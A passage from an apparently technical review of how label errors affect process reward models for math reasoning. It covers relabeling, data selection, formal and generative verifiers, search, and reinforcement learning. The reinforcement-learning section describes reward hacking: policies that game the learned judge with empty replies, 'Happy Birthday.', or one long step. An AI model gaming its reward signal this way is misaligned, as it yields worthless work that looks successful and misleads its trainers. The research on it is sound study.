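| 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.99 |

In the first row, relabeling removes most of the mistakes. In the last row, the few accurate labels differ most from the PRM's score, so relabeling replaces them with 0.9. Relabeling works much like a majority vote among similar steps, so it corrects occasional errors but makes common ones nearly universal.

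Xie and colleagues assume that few labels are still wrong after the judge's corrections, so a strong disagreement between a label and a score more likely means that the label is wrong. The higher F1 suggests this was true often enough, although the extra rounds of training may also have helped. But when they tested the same completer and judge on steps from PRM800K, only 69.3% of the corrected labels matched the human ones. Checking a random sample of the overwritten labels by hand would show how many of the changes were mistakes.

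One of the paper's examples shows why such a check would be useful. A solution converts the base-3 number 212 to base 10. The PRM trained on raw labels scored this step at 0.40, and the PRM trained on the corrected labels scored it at 0.89. The paper calls the step correct and the low score an error. But the step is printed as 2 × 3² + 1 × 3¹ + 1 = 18 + 3 + 2 = 23, and the last term before the first equals sign should be 2. The result is right, and the slip may only be in the paper's typesetting, but a strict labeler could reject the step.

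### Choosing better examples

Li and colleagues left the labels alone and looked for the most useful solutions to train on. They ranked each solution by

(m(1 − m) + 0.05) · R,

where m is the share of its steps labeled correct and R is the average rollout success rate of those steps. The formula favors solutions that contain both correct and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rest on more than a lucky rollout.

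With one of the two base models, training on the top 10% of the data gave a score of 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random 10% and 65.1 for the full dataset. With a quarter of the data, ranking by R alone gave 62.8 and random selection gave 63.4. A PRM seems to learn little from reliable labels if nearly all of them mark steps as correct.

### Formal checkers, written judgments and error types

Formal proof checkers can provide labels with almost no noise. FoVer, the method in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, has language models write solutions in formal notation and checks each step separately with the programs Z3 and Isabelle.

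Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C", and "A is true". A solution first derives B from A and "A implies B". It then derives C from B and "A implies B", citing the wrong premise. To check the second step, Z3 looks for a case in which B and "A implies B" are true but C is false. It finds one, so the step is wrong, even though C does follow from the original premises.

Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 steps this way, half of them wrong, and trained two models on them. They tested how well the models ranked correct steps above wrong ones in ProcessBench, where random ranking would score 50. One model improved from 67.4 to 77.3 and the other from 75.9 to 85.8, so training on formal logic and proofs transferred to ordinary written mathematics. The gains in best-of-7 were much smaller, averaging 1.7 and 1.4 points across four math test sets.

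Training a model on accurate labels for formal steps can still lead it to apply the wrong standard to informal ones. One solution to 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9 rounds an upper bound of 5.444… to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer because x is a whole number. The untrained model scored this step at 1.00, while the FoVer-trained model scored it at 0.68.

*Generative* verifiers write out an analysis of each step before judging it. One example, ThinkPRM by Khalifa and colleagues, was trained on a small filtered dataset. Pala and colleagues noted that such datasets usually keep only analyses that match human step labels. Suppose 5% of the human labels are wrong, the model judges about 80% of steps correctly, and their errors are independent. Both would then be wrong on 1% of steps and right on 76%, so only about 1.3% of the labels that pass the filter would be wrong. Label errors would survive more often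 on subtle mistakes that both people and models miss.

The main disadvantage of reasoning models that write out their judgments is that they are slow. In tests by Ding and colleagues, one such model scored 0.5 solutions per second, while their PRM, which was of similar size, scored 44.

Pala and colleagues trained PathFinder-PRM to predict mathematical errors and contradictions separately before scoring a step. A PRM800K step rated neutral counts as free of both errors but not as a good step, so the model can distinguish a useless step from a false one.

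Adding 55,000 samples on which rollout labels and a judge agreed raised the model's ProcessBench F1 from 65.2 to 69.5. On PRMBench, the full model scored 67.7. It scored 67.3 when it predicted errors without separating the two types of error, and 64.9 when it predicted everything at once. Judging errors before usefulness therefore seems to matter more than naming the type of error.

### Best-of-N and guided search

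Noisy labels can make best-of-N selection less accurate than using no PRM. Xie and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model. With raw rollout labels, the chosen answer was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the model's single most likely solution. The corrected labels raised accuracy to 74.7%, and relabeling raised it to 75.9%, only 0.1 points above majority voting. On solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, the relabeled PRM was slightly worse than majority voting, at 65.4% against 66.3%.

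PRMs can help more when a different model writes the solutions. On solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, Ding and colleagues got 57.2% with their PRM, compared with 53.2% for majority voting. Even there, PRMs that judged steps more accurately didn't always score higher. A PRM with a ProcessBench F1 of 31.3 reached 57.4%, while the Qwen team's released PRM, with an F1 of 73.5, reached 55.4%.

In guided search, the PRM chooses each step before the model writes the next one, so it has many more chances to pick a bad step. Suppose 1% of candidate steps are wrong but the PRM scores them above every correct alternative. A model writing ten steps without guidance would include such a step about 10% of the time. If the PRM picks the best of eight candidates at each step, it scores 80 candidates, and the probability of choosing at least one such step is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%. Sampling more candidates per step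 raises this probability.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) reports a guided search in which the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to an impossible step, which required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. The search ended in a wrong answer. The paper attributes such scores to patterns in the wording that mislead the PRM, and doesn't trace them to mislabeled training steps.

Better error detection doesn't always improve a search. With eight candidates per step, PathFinder-PRM averaged 48.3% across six test sets, while the Qwen team's PRM averaged 46.8% despite its higher ProcessBench F1.

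### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) changes to get higher scores. If a were the same for every correct step and b were the same for every wrong step, the policy could raise its expected score only by making its steps more likely to be correct. If b varies, the policy can also raise it by producing the kinds of wrong step that the PRM overrates. In the earlier example, the policy would gain more from a wrong step scored at 0.83 than from a correct one scored at 0.57.

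The published failures are cruder than this. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes policies that learned to answer a math problem with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, because the PRM scored these responses highly. Such responses are unlike normal worked solutions, so the cause is probably a lack of similar training examples rather than wrong labels. In another case, the policy put its whole solution into one very long step, which the paper attributes to how the training method compared responses with different numbers of steps.

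Its remedy was to add rewards based on checking the final answer. These should stop a policy from earning full reward with an empty response, but they wouldn't catch a wrong step that still leads to the right answer.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found similar behavior with two kinds of PRM. The policy trained with a supervised PRM eventually wrote empty or nonsensical responses. The policy trained with a PRM that used no step labels failed substantially later, by writing a single step and stopping. The paper suggests that the supervised PRM may have overfitted to labeling patterns in its data, but also gives a difference in training method as a possible cause.

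The evidence on wrong answer keys is better. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained policies on final answers with known shares of wrong annotations. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, and even 20–30% caused a measurable loss. With all annotations wrong, accuracy on AIME was 11.4% lower than with clean data, and the average solution shrank from 1,343 to 932 tokens. At 50% noise, training methods designed to tolerate noise still all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data.

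Those results may not carry over to step labels. A wrong answer key affects the reward directly, whereas a PRM averages over many labels, so random mistakes may average out but systematic ones can't. A direct test would be to train policies with PRMs that differ only in the rate and kind of label errors, then have experts count the wrong steps in the policies' solutions. Xie and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning because they lacked the computing power.

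### Public step labels in 2026

Researchers still regularly use PRM800K, including in 2026 papers by Agrawal et al. and Lafuente-Mercado et al. Math-Shepherd's labeling method is also common, but newer projects usually generate their own solutions and rollouts. The 2026 papers by Han et al. and Xie et al. both use Math-Shepherd's released PRM as a baseline and train on new data.

Training a model to solve problems depends less on step labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several reinforcement learning methods that use PRMs, but one of them, PRIME, derives its step rewards from final outcomes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checking of answers and code as the most direct way to get rewards at scale. It treats learned reward models as a way to extend training to tasks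 where such checks aren't available.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a policy can game a PRM because it is a learned judge, a weakness that checkable rewards had removed. It proposes checking each step with a program instead. That works when the steps are program operations with declared input and output types, but a proof written in ordinary language has no such types to check.
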